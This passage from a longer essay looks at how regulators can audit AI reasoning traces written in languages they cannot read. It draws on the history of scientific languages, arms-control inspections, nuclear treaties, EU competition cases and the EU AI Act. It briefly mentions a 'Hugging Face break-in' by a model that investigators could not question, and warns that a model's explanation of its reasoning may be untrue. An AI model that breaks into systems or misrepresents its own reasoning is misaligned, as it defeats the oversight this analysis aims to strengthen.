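The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the exercise on ten languages, Singapore ran all the tests on its own platform, wrote the guide for the human reviewers, and led the analysis. Kenya reviewed the Kiswahili responses and wrote the chapter on them. Kenya did much more in the exercise on agents, where it wrote ten new fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and built the simulated tools for them. Both reports credit its staff as co-authors, but neither records Kenya running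 a model, and Kenya's own tasks were scored with the lead institute's instruments.

Canada, like Kenya, has no documented model runs, so poverty alone doesn't explain their absence. Canada translated, reviewed and analysed Cantonese and Farsi, a role much like Kenya's. Australia ran its own tests in both of the later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran theirs in the exercise on agents. Adan and colleagues can't tell from the documents whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models and couldn't, or were content with the work they had.

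They also observe that the graders did worst in the languages of the participants with the least control over infrastructure, though they don't claim that one caused the other. The observation fits Kiswahili better than Telugu or Hindi, because no Indian institute took part. A simpler explanation is that models have less text to learn from in all three languages. Control matters more for correcting the graders' errors. Kenyan reviewers were well placed to notice when a grader misjudged Kiswahili, but it was up to the lead institute to change the grader and rerun the test.

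A shortage of language skills is therefore a different problem from a shortage of computing power or access, and fixing one does not fix the other. Kenya had people who knew Kiswahili but lacked the computers and model access to run its own tests, while the leading institutes had the computers and models but lacked the language skills.

Computing power can be the smallest obstacle to evaluating AI. Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects, one of which tested AI on ultrasound scans of unborn babies. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans, and a team in Barcelona designed the study and ran it on a single consumer graphics card. The hospitals took no part in the analysis, but the price of hardware was not the reason. In Uganda, Sunbird AI used a grant to pay for a speech recognition study that it controlled from start to finish and that needed about 20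 hours of computing on advanced chips.

Across the twelve projects, African teams that controlled the design but not the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The distinction still matters in practice, because a team that depends on a company's free credits may be able to publish whatever it likes this year but have no way to test next year's model.

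The Greek authority has plenty of people who can read Greek. To use the traces, it also needs good English or a good translation, the raw traces themselves, and a way to rerun the ministry's system. The test with two surnames, for instance, would take little computing power, but the officials would need permission to submit the same application many times. A grant for computers would not get them that permission or the raw traces. If they got the traces and found that the supplier's grader kept missing remarks about surnames, they could report this, but only the supplier could fix the grader.

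## What the history of scientific languages shows

Scientists had the Greek officials' problem long before AI models existed. To check someone's work, a scientist has to read it, in the original or in translation, so the languages scientists publish in largely determine who can check whom. In *Scientific Babel* (2015), the historian Michael Gordin traces how scientists' choice of languages changed.

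### From Latin to English

Latin suited scholars partly because it was nobody's native language. Shapin points out in *Confusion of Tongues* that this made it neutral among the people who had learned it. Gordin told Inside Higher Ed that Latin's position depended on the Catholic Church, which had close ties to education, and on a scholarly community so small and scattered that it needed a common language. The Reformation weakened the Church's hold. Meanwhile, more people took up science and engineering, and many wanted to write for patrons and clients close to home.

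Newton published his *Principia* in Latin in 1687 and his *Opticks* in English in 1704. A Latin version followed two years later, according to Prospect. A scholar in Padua who knew no English had to wait for it to read a book that an instrument maker in London could read at once.

By the late nineteenth century, European science had three main languages. Scientific American's *Scientific Babel* (2015), a review of Gordin's book, reports roughly equal numbers of publications in English, French and German between 1880 and 1910, with German ahead of English by 1910. Native speakers of one of the three had to read the other two but could write in their own. Symmetry's *How English became the language of physics* describes scientists who corresponded for years, one writing in English and the other in German.

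This arrangement was fair to those inside it, since each could check the others' work with about the same effort. But a Russian or Japanese chemist had to learn all three languages, and hardly any foreigners could read his work in Russian or Japanese. Invented languages such as Volapük and Esperanto would have spread the burden more evenly, and many scientists took them seriously. Their supporters quarrelled over details, including the right word for "bird", until the First World War made such projects look suspect.

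The war also weakened German as a scientific language. French, British, Belgian and American scientists boycotted their German-speaking colleagues and the German language. The boycott lasted only about a decade, but by then the United States had dismantled much of the language teaching that had enabled its scientists to read German. The Nazi government then forced thousands of Jewish scientists out of their posts, refused visas to foreign researchers and stopped academics from travelling abroad.

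After 1945 the United States had the money for graduate schools and conferences, and anyone who wanted to attend needed English. In the 1970s, scientists in Scandinavia, southern Europe and Latin America who had preferred to publish in French or German switched to English. More than 90% of indexed articles in the natural sciences are now in English. This presumably helps explain why so much of the technical text used to train AI models is in English.

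### "Periodic" and "stepwise"

In 1869 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements by atomic weight and found that their chemical properties recur. Lithium is a soft, reactive metal. The next few heavier elements behave differently, but sodium, which comes after them, is much like lithium, and potassium, later in the sequence, is much like both. Mendeleev's Russian article called this *periodichnost*, or periodicity.

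A German abstract with the table and eight comments appeared the same year in the *Zeitschrift für Chemie*. Its first comment called the variation *stufenweise*, "stepwise". Stepwise change need not repeat, so the German word left out the repetition, which was the main discovery.

The German chemist Lothar Meyer published his own system in 1870, in a more prestigious journal. He praised Mendeleev's abstract but presented it as an aid to his own discovery that the elements' properties were periodic. The two men fought over the credit for years. Gordin (2013), in *The table and the word*, argues that the dispute depended on whether publications in Russian counted. Mendeleev had been first if they did, but Meyer had a case if a discovery counted only once German chemists could read it.

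Chemists were at first inclined to credit both men, but later credited Mendeleev alone. Princeton University (2019) attributes this partly to how aggressively he defended his claim. It also helped that he had predicted unknown elements, and that chemists found three of them (gallium, scandium and germanium) over the next two decades.

The mistake got past people who were well placed to catch it. The journal's editor, Friedrich Beilstein, was a bilingual native of St Petersburg, according to *Monoglot Empire* (2015), the Toynbee Prize Foundation's interview with Gordin. The table was also on the page, with lithium, sodium, potassium, rubidium and caesium in one row. Le Moyne College's *Mendeleev's First Periodic Table*, an annotated English translation of the abstract, notes that the repetition is apparent in the table even though the wording obscures it. Meyer understood such tables as well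 as anyone, and he still took the wrong word for Mendeleev's view. An official who reads "note the name" in a translated trace, where the English had "flag the name", has much less to alert her to the mistake.

Mendeleev could at least point to the Russian original. Other Russian chemists learned to make it clear that their work had one. When Aleksandr Butlerov arranged a German edition of his work, he insisted on having "Translated from the Russian" prominently on the cover. Such a label is easy to add, and readers who see it know there is another text to consult if something looks odd.

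### How the United States read Soviet science

During the Cold War, English speakers often couldn't read important scientific work because it was in Russian. The Soviet government had closed its foreign-language scientific journals, the last in 1947. Russian articles rose from 2.5% of the world's chemistry abstracts in 1913 to 23% in 1970, and few American scientists knew any Russian.

They may not have known how much they were missing. A 1965 survey found that 14% of the papers in the English-language *Physics Abstracts* were in Russian, compared with 24% in a Soviet equivalent. The survey appears in *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of ALPAC, a committee that advised the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation on machine translation.

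One American answer was cover-to-cover translation, in which translators put every article in each issue of a Soviet journal into English. The company Consultants Bureau hired graduate students and Russian émigrés at piece rates, and by the mid-1950s it was producing 34,000 pages a year without subsidy. The National Science Foundation later paid for translations of other journals, including 30 in 1964.

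Nobody had to guess from a Russian title which articles were worth translating, but the subsidised journals came out 15 to 26 weeks after the translators received the originals, and much of the content was mediocre. When American journals had their referees judge translated articles from three Soviet journals, the referees would have accepted 31% of those in physiology, 23% in biophysics and 76% in cancer research. ALPAC concluded that agencies should mostly translate what people asked for, which is sensible if people know what to ask for.

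The other answer was the computer. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated simple Russian sentences, such as "TNT is produced from coal", into English. Over the next decade, government agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work. Ordinary scientific prose proved much harder. In an article on space biology, the Air Force's program turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". (The Russian words can mean either.) Editors therefore had to correct the output, which made it slower and more expensive than paying people to translate from scratch:

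| Method | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers working for a government translation service | $21.60 | 15 days for 50 pages |
| Air Force contractors | $33 | about 75 days |
| Air Force program, corrected by editors | $36 | 109 days |

The program's raw output cost only $7.63 per 1,000 words, but people took twice as long to read it. ALPAC worked out when that was worth it:

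saving = human cost − machine cost − readers × hourly pay × extra hours

The extra reading time was 0.08 hours per 1,000 words, and an analyst cost $10 an hour. With N readers, the saving in dollars is:

21.60 − 7.63 − N × 10 × 0.08 = 13.97 − 0.80N

The saving reaches zero at about 17.5 readers, so raw output saved money only for documents with 17 readers or fewer. One agency routinely made 175 copies of its translations. If each copy had one reader, using raw output would have lost the agency about $126 per 1,000 words.

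The formula includes readers' time but not their mistakes. In tests with physics texts, people who read raw machine translations scored 29% lower on comprehension than people who read human translations. Those who read corrected machine translations still scored 13% lower, and they had less reason to suspect errors.

ALPAC also suggested that heavy users learn Russian. Studies it cites found that a scientist could learn to read Russian in his own field in 200 hours or less. At $10 an hour, 200 hours of an analyst's time would be a one-time cost of $2,000, plus the teaching. Translating 1,000 words of Russian for that analyst every working day would cost about $4,750 a year, even at the freelancers' rate.

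The report seriously damaged machine translation research, while cover-to-cover translation continued for decades. The United States wanted these translations so it could read Soviet science, but they also gave scientists in other countries another reason to learn English, which the sponsors probably didn't plan. Scientists in Nigeria or Pakistan could now read Soviet work in English, and Science News' *How English became science's lingua franca* reports that scientists elsewhere found it easier to buy the American translations than to learn Russian.

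### What a common language saves and what it hides

The arithmetic in favour of a common language is hard to argue with. If people write in n languages and everyone is to read everything, translators have to cover n(n − 1) directions, because each language needs a translation into every other. If everything goes through one of those languages, they need only 2(n − 1), one into the common language and one out of it for each of the others. For 24 languages, the number of official languages in the European Union:

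24 × 23 = 552 directions without a common language

2 × 23 = 46 directions with one

Adding a 25th language would add 48 translation directions if every pair is translated directly, but only two if all translation goes through one shared language. The old arrangement of English, French and German worked because three languages make only six directions, and a scientist had to learn to read only two languages besides his own. With 24 languages he would have to learn 23, which nobody could do.

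One disadvantage is that a Greek text then reaches a Portuguese reader through two translations. If each loses a tenth of the important passages, the reader gets 81% of them.

The figure of 46 also holds only if someone does all the translating, in both directions. In science, most of the translation into English falls to native speakers of other languages. They have to write in English, which the survey of environmental scientists found they also read more slowly. Gordin adds that a gifted student with no aptitude for English is almost certainly shut out of a scientific career. A good deal of scientific work never appears in English.

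For *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science* (2016), Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland searched Google Scholar in 16 languages for documents from 2014 about biodiversity conservation. Of the 75,513 they found, 35.6% were not in English. About half of a sample of the Spanish documents and 35% of a sample of the Japanese ones had neither a title nor an abstract in English, so an English search would miss them.

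Giving a non-English paper an English title may not make it much easier to find. Amano had published six papers in Japanese, all with English titles, and four of them didn't come up when he searched Google Scholar for those titles.

Google Scholar includes many minor reports, so a third of the documents may not contain a third of the knowledge. *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity* is a better guide because it counted only peer-reviewed studies that tested whether a conservation measure works. It found 1,234 in other languages and 4,412 in English. The non-English studies increased the area covered by the evidence by 12% to 25% and the number of species by 5% to 32%, but tended to have weaker designs. Someone who reads only English therefore has most of the evidence but lacks it for particular places and species, and can't tell from the English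 literature which ones they are.

Research published in English can also fail to reach people who work in other languages. Amano and his co-authors surveyed the directors of protected areas in Spain, and 13 of the 24 who replied called language a barrier to using scientific papers. The sample is small, but these directors are in much the same position as the Greek officials. They are legally responsible for land, and much of the research on managing it is in a language they find hard to read. Some of that research may well be by Spanish scientists, who publish in English because it helps their careers.

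The best-known example of overlooked work concerns bird flu. In January 2004, Chinese researchers reported in a Chinese veterinary journal that the H5N1 strain had infected pigs. Virologists worry about this because a pig can catch human flu at the same time, and the two viruses may then exchange genes and produce one that spreads easily between people. A second paper followed in May. On 20 August, one of the researchers, Chen Hualan, presented the results at a conference in Beijing, and WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004) announced the same day that natural infection of pigs with H5N1 had "not been previously reported". Cyranoski (2004), in *Bird flu data languish in Chinese journals*, found the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency hurrying to get the papers translated. (Chinese is one of the WHO's official languages.)

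Language was only part of the problem. The trade publication eFeedLink (2004) notes that the journal printed short abstracts in English, and the January abstract ended with a call for "urgent attention" to pandemic preparedness. Nobody at either agency seems to have read it. *China confirms avian flu in pigs, but clarification needed* (CIDRAP News, 2004) reports that the Chinese agriculture ministry said it had made the finding public, while the UN agency said it had received no official report. The delay may have done little harm, because Chen later described the amount of virus in the pigs as extremely small. But the agencies could not have known that during the seven months before they learned of the paper.

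It also shows the weakness of ALPAC's advice to translate on request. The two agencies would surely have requested this paper in January if they had known what was in it.

The common language therefore puts people who read only English at a disadvantage too. A Chinese virologist with good English can check both Chinese and American work, while an American who knows no Chinese can check only the American work. Similarly, an AI auditor in Shanghai who knows English can read both Chinese and English traces, while one in Berkeley who knows only English needs a translator for the Chinese ones.

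### Where the comparison with AI fails

Scientists chose their language with readers in mind, even if wars and careers narrowed the choice, whereas a model's thinking language is mostly a by-product of its training. This makes the model's language easier to change in some ways. Scientists took most of a century to settle on English, and tens of thousands of people had to change their habits. A developer can switch a model to another language with a few weeks of further training, though the model may become less accurate, and a regulator would have to persuade only a few companies.

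The amount of text is also much larger. ALPAC's cost estimates used an imaginary agency whose 50 analysts together read 11 million words of Russian a year. If the Greek ministry's 10,000 traces average 1,000 words each, one system in one ministry produces nearly as much, 10 million words. An in-house translator in the 1960s managed about 2,000 words a day, so translating the traces would have taken 23 translators working for a year. Most traces will also never be read, unlike scientific papers, which were written for readers.

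Machine translation can now handle that volume. It costs very little, takes hours instead of months, and between major languages its output is far better than "cages of different fabrics". It would easily come out ahead under ALPAC's formula, particularly for a trace with one reader. It also weakens the numerical argument for a common language, since one program can cover all 552 translation directions.

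Checking the translations still takes a lot of work, and the amount depends on the number of directions. If a bilingual checker needs about 300 passages to show that omissions are rare in one direction, 552 directions need about 166,000 passages and 46 need about 14,000. If all the traces are in English, regulators need only the 23 directions out of English, or about 7,000 passages. This is a practical reason to leave traces in English and put the effort into good translations, provided that someone checks them.

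Science also had ways of correcting translation errors that traces lack. Mendeleev knew what he had written and complained about the mistranslation for years. Other chemists could test his predictions without reading Russian. If a program mistranslates a trace, the model that produced it won't flag the error. In the housing case, the applicant has the most reason to object, but she has seen only the letter.

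## How other regulated fields settle the language of evidence

Nuclear regulators, weapons inspectors and competition officials also have to judge evidence from people who work in other languages. Treaties and courts have given them rules for this, which can be compared on four points: which language the evidence must be in, who pays for translation, which version counts if two differ, and which languages the person checking the evidence must be able to read or speak.

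### Nuclear safety: reports in one designated language

Under the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), for which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) acts as secretariat, countries check each other's safety work. Each member writes a report on how it has met its obligations, and the members meet at least every three years to review the reports. In this peer review, each country presents its report and answers questions from the others (IAEA, 2024).

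Article 26 sets the language rules. The meetings use Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, unless the members decide otherwise. A country may write its report in a single designated language, which the members must agree on by consensus, or in its national language if it also supplies a translation into the designated one. The secretariat will translate a report only if someone pays for it, and only from one of the languages of the meeting, so Greece would have to find its own translator for a report in Greek.

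This arrangement saves a great deal of translation. The convention needed 22 members to take effect. If 22 countries each wrote in a different language, and each wanted to read all the other reports in its own, they would need:

22 × 21 = 462 translations without a designated language

22 − 1 = 21 translations with one

The second figure is so low because nobody has to translate the reports out of the designated language. A country pays to translate its own report but gets no help reading the other 21. If its officials read the designated language badly, they will need extra time, like the scientists who read English as a second language.

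Having the author supply the translation helps because a country's own engineers know what the report means and could catch a mistake like "stepwise" for "periodic". But they could also choose the mildest available word for an embarrassing fault. Article 26 doesn't require anyone else to check the translation, and it doesn't specify which version counts if the translation and the original differ.

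This gap is probably tolerable for the convention, because little depends on a single word. The authors write for foreign readers and can clear up misunderstandings at the meeting. If members disagree about how to interpret the convention, they are required only to consult each other. A reasoning trace has no author who can explain what it meant. METR and Redwood Research couldn't question the main model in the Hugging Face break-in, and even if they could have, its explanation might not have been true.

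The language rule also covers only the reports. Each country must ensure that its nuclear plants have well-documented safety assessments, overseen by its own regulator, but the convention doesn't specify a language for them. It also doesn't specify one for the information that a country planning a new plant must give its neighbours on request so they can judge the likely effect on their own territory. A Greek official assessing a reactor planned across the border could receive the technical files in a language she can't read. She would have a right to the neighbour's general report in the designated language, but details that would reveal a problem at a particular plant are more likely to be in the files.

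### Arms control: inspectors who speak the language

The United States and the Soviet Union instead made inspectors responsible for handling the language difference. Their Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated land-based missiles with ranges between about 300 and 3,400 miles, and let each side inspect the other's bases. At least two inspectors on each team had to speak the language of the country they were inspecting.

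New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, had the same requirement in its *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without a limit on such weapons for the first time in decades, as Lewis and Stein (2026) discuss in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. Six months later they still had no arms control agreement, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

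Under the INF Treaty, inspectors had to be citizens of the country that sent them. American inspectors therefore had Russian speakers of their own, and didn't have to rely on an interpreter who worked for the Soviet military. An auditor who has only a developer's summary of a trace lacks this protection, because the company she is checking chose its wording.

Two speakers may not be enough, however. An ordinary INF team had up to ten inspectors and could split into groups of at least two. If ten inspectors, two of them Russian speakers, split into five pairs, at least three pairs would have nobody who could read a sign or follow what the escorts were saying to each other. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, known as the CFE Treaty, required every sub-team to be able to communicate freely with its escorts.

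Under the CFE Treaty, the two sides instead settled on a language by notice before each inspection, and both the inspectors and their escorts had to be able to use it. This made sense because the treaty had many members. The American inspection agency practised with teams from 13 NATO countries before the treaty took effect. If its inspectors had needed the language of every country they might visit, the agency would have had to train linguists in a dozen or more languages.

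#### Evidence that needs few words

Two Russian speakers were enough for a team of ten because most of the evidence was physical. INF inspectors looked at and measured missiles and weighed their containers, and someone from each side signed the measurements. Under New START, every missile and heavy bomber carried a unique identifier that inspectors could read for themselves. Site maps were drawn to scale in metric units, with a list of symbols and titles in both English and Russian.

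The inspectors needed language mainly when something was unclear. They could ask their escorts to explain it, and if that didn't resolve the matter, the host photographed the object or building and the question went into the inspection report. Under New START, the escorts could add a complaint about the inspectors' conduct to the report and the team leader could add a reply, so a reader in Moscow or Washington would see both accounts.

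Reasoning traces are almost entirely words, so this method can't replace reading them. It does suit the test with two surnames, because a count of refusals means the same thing in any language.

The timetable also meant the team needed speakers of the language. An ordinary INF inspection could last 24 hours, or 32 with the escorts' agreement, and the team had to finish its report on the spot within four hours of the end. That left no time to send documents away for translation. The Greek authority is under much less time pressure, because it can have a stored trace translated later, as long as the ministry or its supplier keeps it.

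#### What the rule cost

The United States had very little time to find Russian speakers. Forty military staff and two civilians reported to an empty office in Washington on 8 February 1988 to start the On-Site Inspection Agency. The treaty took effect on 1 June, and inspections began a month later. Staff often worked 60 to 70 hours a week that spring, and one officer was assigned to persuade the armed services to release more people, including Russian linguists.

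The agency managed partly by recruiting people who already knew Russian. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, a short history of its work, recounts that the first team leaders had Russian language skills and that a large proportion of the first enlisted staff were Russian linguists. They rehearsed inspections at all 31 American missile sites, and the team playing the inspectors spoke Russian. One officer who took part thought it was in the country's interest to make its mistakes before the real inspections.

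*Arms Control* (1991), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, concluded that a country should identify and hire fully trained inspectors, escorts and linguists four to six months before an arms inspection treaty takes effect. The inspection agency in this case had started less than four months before its treaty took effect.

Training takes longer than that. Most linguists who joined the agency for the CFE Treaty first took a 27-week intermediate Russian course in California, which also introduced them to the vocabulary of arms control. They then spent two weeks in Germany speaking only Russian and studying the treaty's terms for six to seven hours a day. If the Californian course had six hours of teaching a day, it took about 810 hours:

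27 weeks × 5 days × 6 hours = 810 hours

That is about four times as long as ALPAC thought a scientist needed to learn to read Russian in his own field, even though these students already knew some Russian. They had to speak Russian as well as read it, and to argue about a treaty's meaning with an escort whose job was to concede as little as possible.

The United States has continued to train such people in very small numbers. The Defense Language Institute Foreign Language Center describes a class of four who graduated from its interpreting course for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which later took over the inspections. Candidates must pass the course to become military interpreters there.

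The cost of this language work is hard to estimate. GAO found the cost of carrying out the INF Treaty difficult to identify because agencies didn't always record treaty work separately and the available figures didn't include the salaries of full-time military staff. Those salaries probably made up most of what the government spent on language skills.

#### Two texts with equal authority

The INF Treaty's inspection rules exist in English and Russian, and both texts are authentic, so neither takes priority in law. The inspectors who watched the gates of a missile factory full time had to write their monthly reports in both languages. The host country could add comments, and each side kept a signed copy.

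Because both language versions of the treaty had equal authority, neither government could win an argument just by pointing to its own. They had to agree on what the words meant. In May 1988, after the practical talks had raised doubts about how the Soviet Union would interpret the treaty, the two governments exchanged formal notes on nine issues. The US Senate put off its final debate until it had received the notes. The treaty also set up a joint commission to handle later disputes.

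This can work for two governments with two languages and a standing commission, but it would be much harder for the Greek authority. If the model wrote "flag the name" in its English trace and the Greek translation has "note the name", giving both versions equal authority would let the supplier rely on a translator's mistake.

### EU competition cases: the evidence stays in the original

EU competition officials often handle documents in several languages at once. One of their cases led to the rule that best fits the Greek officials' problem.

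In November 1985, officials from the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, made unannounced visits to seven companies and two trade associations. They were investigating makers of welded steel mesh, which builders use to reinforce concrete, and visited more companies in December. In 1987 the Commission sent the companies a statement of objections, a formal document setting out the accusations against them. In 1989 it fined 14 producers a total of about 9.5 million ECU (the unit of account that preceded the euro) for fixing prices, limiting sales and sharing markets.

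One of them, the French company Tréfilunion, went to court over its fine of 1.375 million ECU. One of its complaints was that the Commission had attached the evidence to the statement of objections in the original languages and translated only extracts. Article 3 of Regulation 1, the EU's basic law on languages since 1958, requires EU institutions to write to a company in the language of the company's country. Tréfilunion argued that this rule also covered the attachments, and that leaving them untranslated harmed its defence.

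In *Tréfilunion SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1995), the Court of First Instance rejected the complaint. The statement of objections and the final decision set out the Commission's own position, so Tréfilunion was entitled to have them in French. Attachments from other sources were only material the Commission relied on. It had to show them to Tréfilunion as they were, so that the company could see how the Commission had interpreted them.

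On this view, leaving the evidence untranslated protects the accused. If the Commission had sent only a French translation of an Italian telex, Tréfilunion couldn't have checked it against the original. The judges added that the statement of objections and the decision both gave the relevant extracts in French, so the company knew what facts it had to answer. This probably made them more willing to accept the untranslated attachments. It isn't clear what they would have decided if the Commission had attached a telex in Italian and left the company's lawyers to work out which line mattered.

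EU judges later applied the same rule in a case under the separate treaty on coal and steel.

The court was stricter about access than about translation. Tréfilunion also complained that it had never received two telexes from 1983 that the Commission cited in its decision. According to the court's summary of the law, the Commission can't use a document against a company that it didn't disclose when it sent the statement of objections. The Commission may therefore rely on evidence in a language the company can't read, as long as the company has received that evidence.

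The savings are considerable. The 14 producers came from France, Germany, Italy, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, so they probably needed French, German, Italian and Dutch between them. The judgment mentions an annex numbered 35. If there were 35 documents, each in one of those four languages, translating all of them for everyone would have taken:

35 × 3 = 105 translations

Under the court's rule, the Commission had to translate only its own two documents and the extracts it quoted in them.

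#### The same rule in the housing case

Regulation 1 applies only to the EU's institutions, but the Greek officials could organise their file in the same way. They would write their decision in Greek, quote the important lines of the trace in Greek translation and attach the English pages, which would count as the evidence. If the supplier thought the translation should say "note" instead of "flag", both sides could check the word the model had used.

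Attaching the whole trace also protects against selective quotation. An official who believes the system discriminates might quote the remark about the applicant's surname but leave out the next words, "Wait, not relevant". The supplier's lawyers would find the missing words in the attached pages.

The applicant would be worse off than Tréfilunion, because a steel company facing a large fine can hire a translator for the documents it can't read, and someone who has just lost a housing benefit probably can't. Yet she may be the only person who would notice that the model had misunderstood *filoxenoúmeni*. She would have to hope that the officials had quoted that passage too.

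### When these rules work

The table compares the answers to the four questions.

| | Nuclear safety reports | Missile inspections | EU competition cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | The designated language | Mostly measurements, with some documents in English and Russian | The company's language for the accusation and decision, the original for other people's documents |
| Who pays | The country that wrote the report | Each side, for its own speakers | The Commission, for its own documents and the extracts it quotes |
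| Version that counts | Not settled in the language article | Both language versions of the INF Treaty | The original, for the evidence |
| What the reader needs | The designated language | Two speakers on each team | The original language, or a translator |

None of these rules requires anyone to translate all the evidence. The nuclear convention's translation rule covers a general report but not the plants' files, and the Commission translates its accusation but only parts of the supporting documents. Partial translation keeps the cost down, but it works only if someone the reader can trust has read the rest. For a nuclear plant, that is the national regulator. In a cartel case, it is the Commission's officials and then the company's lawyers. In the housing case, possibly nobody outside the supplier has read the English pages.

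Who pays for a translation also affects how far the reader can trust it. When the author pays, as under the nuclear convention, the reader gets a translation cheaply but has to accept the author's choice of words. A reader who pays, as the missile inspectors' governments did, gets an independent translation but needs money and several months' notice, and a small authority might have neither. An author's translation is less risky if the reader also gets the original and can have parts of the translation checked against it. This is one reason the European court's insistence on showing companies the actual documents matters.

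The two treaties also depended on reciprocity. American inspectors visited Soviet bases and Soviet inspectors visited American ones, so a government that hindered the other side's linguists could expect the same treatment. Members of the nuclear convention also review each other's reports. A software supplier never audits the Greek authority, so it doesn't have this reason to be helpful. In that respect the authority is more like the Commission, which could enter the steel companies' offices without warning and fine them. The Commission needed legal powers and a court to enforce its rule on languages, but it didn't need the companies' goodwill.

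The comparison is weakest on volume. The Commission had dozens of documents in the steel case, and its officials could read them all before deciding which lines to translate. The Greek officials could easily afford to translate 20 revealing traces properly and attach the English originals. But they first have to find those 20 among 10,000, so a person or program has to go through all 10,000 in English or in a translation that nobody has fully checked.

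## What AI laws now say about language

The Greek officials would look first to the EU's AI Act, which classes systems used to decide who qualifies for essential public benefits as high-risk. Authorities can request documents about such a system, in a language they can read, from the company that provides it. They can also request the system's logs, but only in whatever language the logs are in. Whether the officials can request a reasoning trace in a language they can read therefore depends on whether it counts as documentation or as a log.

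The officials can't use either right yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July, they will apply to benefits systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products such as lifts and medical devices from 2 August 2028. The amendment didn't change the wording of the main language clause, Article 21. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the same law, lists no changes to the articles between 17 and 25.

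### Documents in the reader's language

Under Article 21 of the AI Act, when an authority makes a reasoned request, the provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) must hand over everything necessary to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with the changes marked, this material must be in a language that the authority can easily understand. The language must be an official EU language indicated by the country concerned.

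Greece could indicate Greek, and the supplier would then have to produce Greek documents, presumably at its own expense. Greece could also indicate English, to make the paperwork easier for foreign suppliers.

The Act's other clauses on documents for high-risk systems differ in small ways:

| Document | Who provides it | Required language |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the system complies (Article 21) | Provider | An official EU language that the country indicates and the authority easily understands |
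| The same proof (Article 23) | Importer | One that the authority easily understands |
| Proof of the distributor's own checks (Article 24) | Distributor | None specified |
| Declaration of conformity (Article 47) | Provider | One that the national authorities easily understand |
| Certificate (Article 44) | Outside testing body | One that authorities in the testing body's own country easily understand |
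| Appointment of an EU representative (Article 22) | Representative of a non-EU provider | An official EU language that the authority indicates |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider | None named, but users must be able to understand them |

The importer's clause does not let the country choose the language. An importer who sent English documents to Athens could argue that the officials understand English easily, and the officials might agree. But the Spanish experiment with trainee teachers suggests that officials can find a document easy to understand and still miss what is wrong with it.

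The declaration of conformity is the only one of these documents that the supplier must translate without being asked. It is a signed statement that the system meets the requirements, and a supplier could sign it without having read any traces. The housing case would involve no certificate, because providers of benefits systems assess their own compliance (Article 43). So the Act doesn't require anyone outside the supplier to examine the system before the ministry starts using it.

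The language rule for the instructions is in recital 72, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act but don't create duties by themselves. In the version that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the instructions should be in a language that the intended users easily understand, "as determined by the Member State concerned". They must also explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the system's logs. The ministry could therefore receive a manual in Greek for interpreting logs written in English.

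### Is a reasoning trace a log?

The second paragraph of Article 21 requires the provider to give the authority access, on request, to the system's automatically generated logs, as far as the provider controls them. It has no language requirement.

The language of most logs hardly matters, because a reader who doesn't know it can still work out a line with a date, an application number and the word "refused". A reasoning trace is harder to work out because it may be several pages of prose. The Act's description of logs doesn't mention traces.

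Article 12 describes logs as the automatic recording of events over a system's lifetime. The system must be able to record events that help people spot risks, track its performance after release and monitor its daily operation. A trace fits this description fairly well because software produces it automatically. The risks include those to fundamental rights, so a remark about an applicant's surname is the kind of thing that people monitoring the system should notice.

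On the other hand, "events" suggests things that happen at a particular time, such as a user logging in. Article 12 lists the minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features. Those systems must log when someone used them, which database they searched, which input led to a match and who checked the result, none of which resembles reasoning. A supplier could say that it logs each application and each decision, and that the text in between is just part of the computation.

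The officials might not know whether to argue that the trace is a log. If it is, they have a right to see it but can't insist on Greek. If it isn't, they would have to request it as documentation. The supplier would then have to provide it in Greek, but only if it is necessary to show that the system complies. The supplier would probably answer that its test results are enough to show this.

The language requirement in the first paragraph of Article 21 probably does not cover logs. Article 21 deals with logs in a separate paragraph that does not repeat the requirement, and translating every line of every log would cost a lot and bring little benefit. However, Article 22, which sets out what the EU representative of a foreign provider must give an authority, treats access to logs as part of "all the information and documentation". If logs are a kind of documentation, the language requirement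 could cover them too. Unfortunately, the narrower reading excludes the few logs that do need translating.

The Commission must publish guidelines on applying Article 12 and other articles, and could use them to settle whether a trace is a log. If it doesn't, a court will probably have to decide.

Even a favourable answer might not produce the trace, because the provider only has to share logs under its control. If the ministry's supplier built its system on a closed model, the raw trace stays with the model's developer. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the supplier needs to comply with the Act. The agreement could include raw traces, but the article doesn't mention them.

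The logs may also be deleted before anyone asks for them. The provider has to keep its technical documentation for ten years but its logs for only six months, unless the system's purpose or another law requires a different period. If an applicant complains in the seventh month, the provider might still have the technical documentation but no record of what the system wrote about her.

Article 78 could also cause trouble. It requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, protect it, and delete it when they no longer need it. The officials want 10,000 traces to find 20 that matter, and a supplier could call that excessive. The officials would also have to be careful about pasting confidential traces into a commercial translation program.

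### General-purpose models

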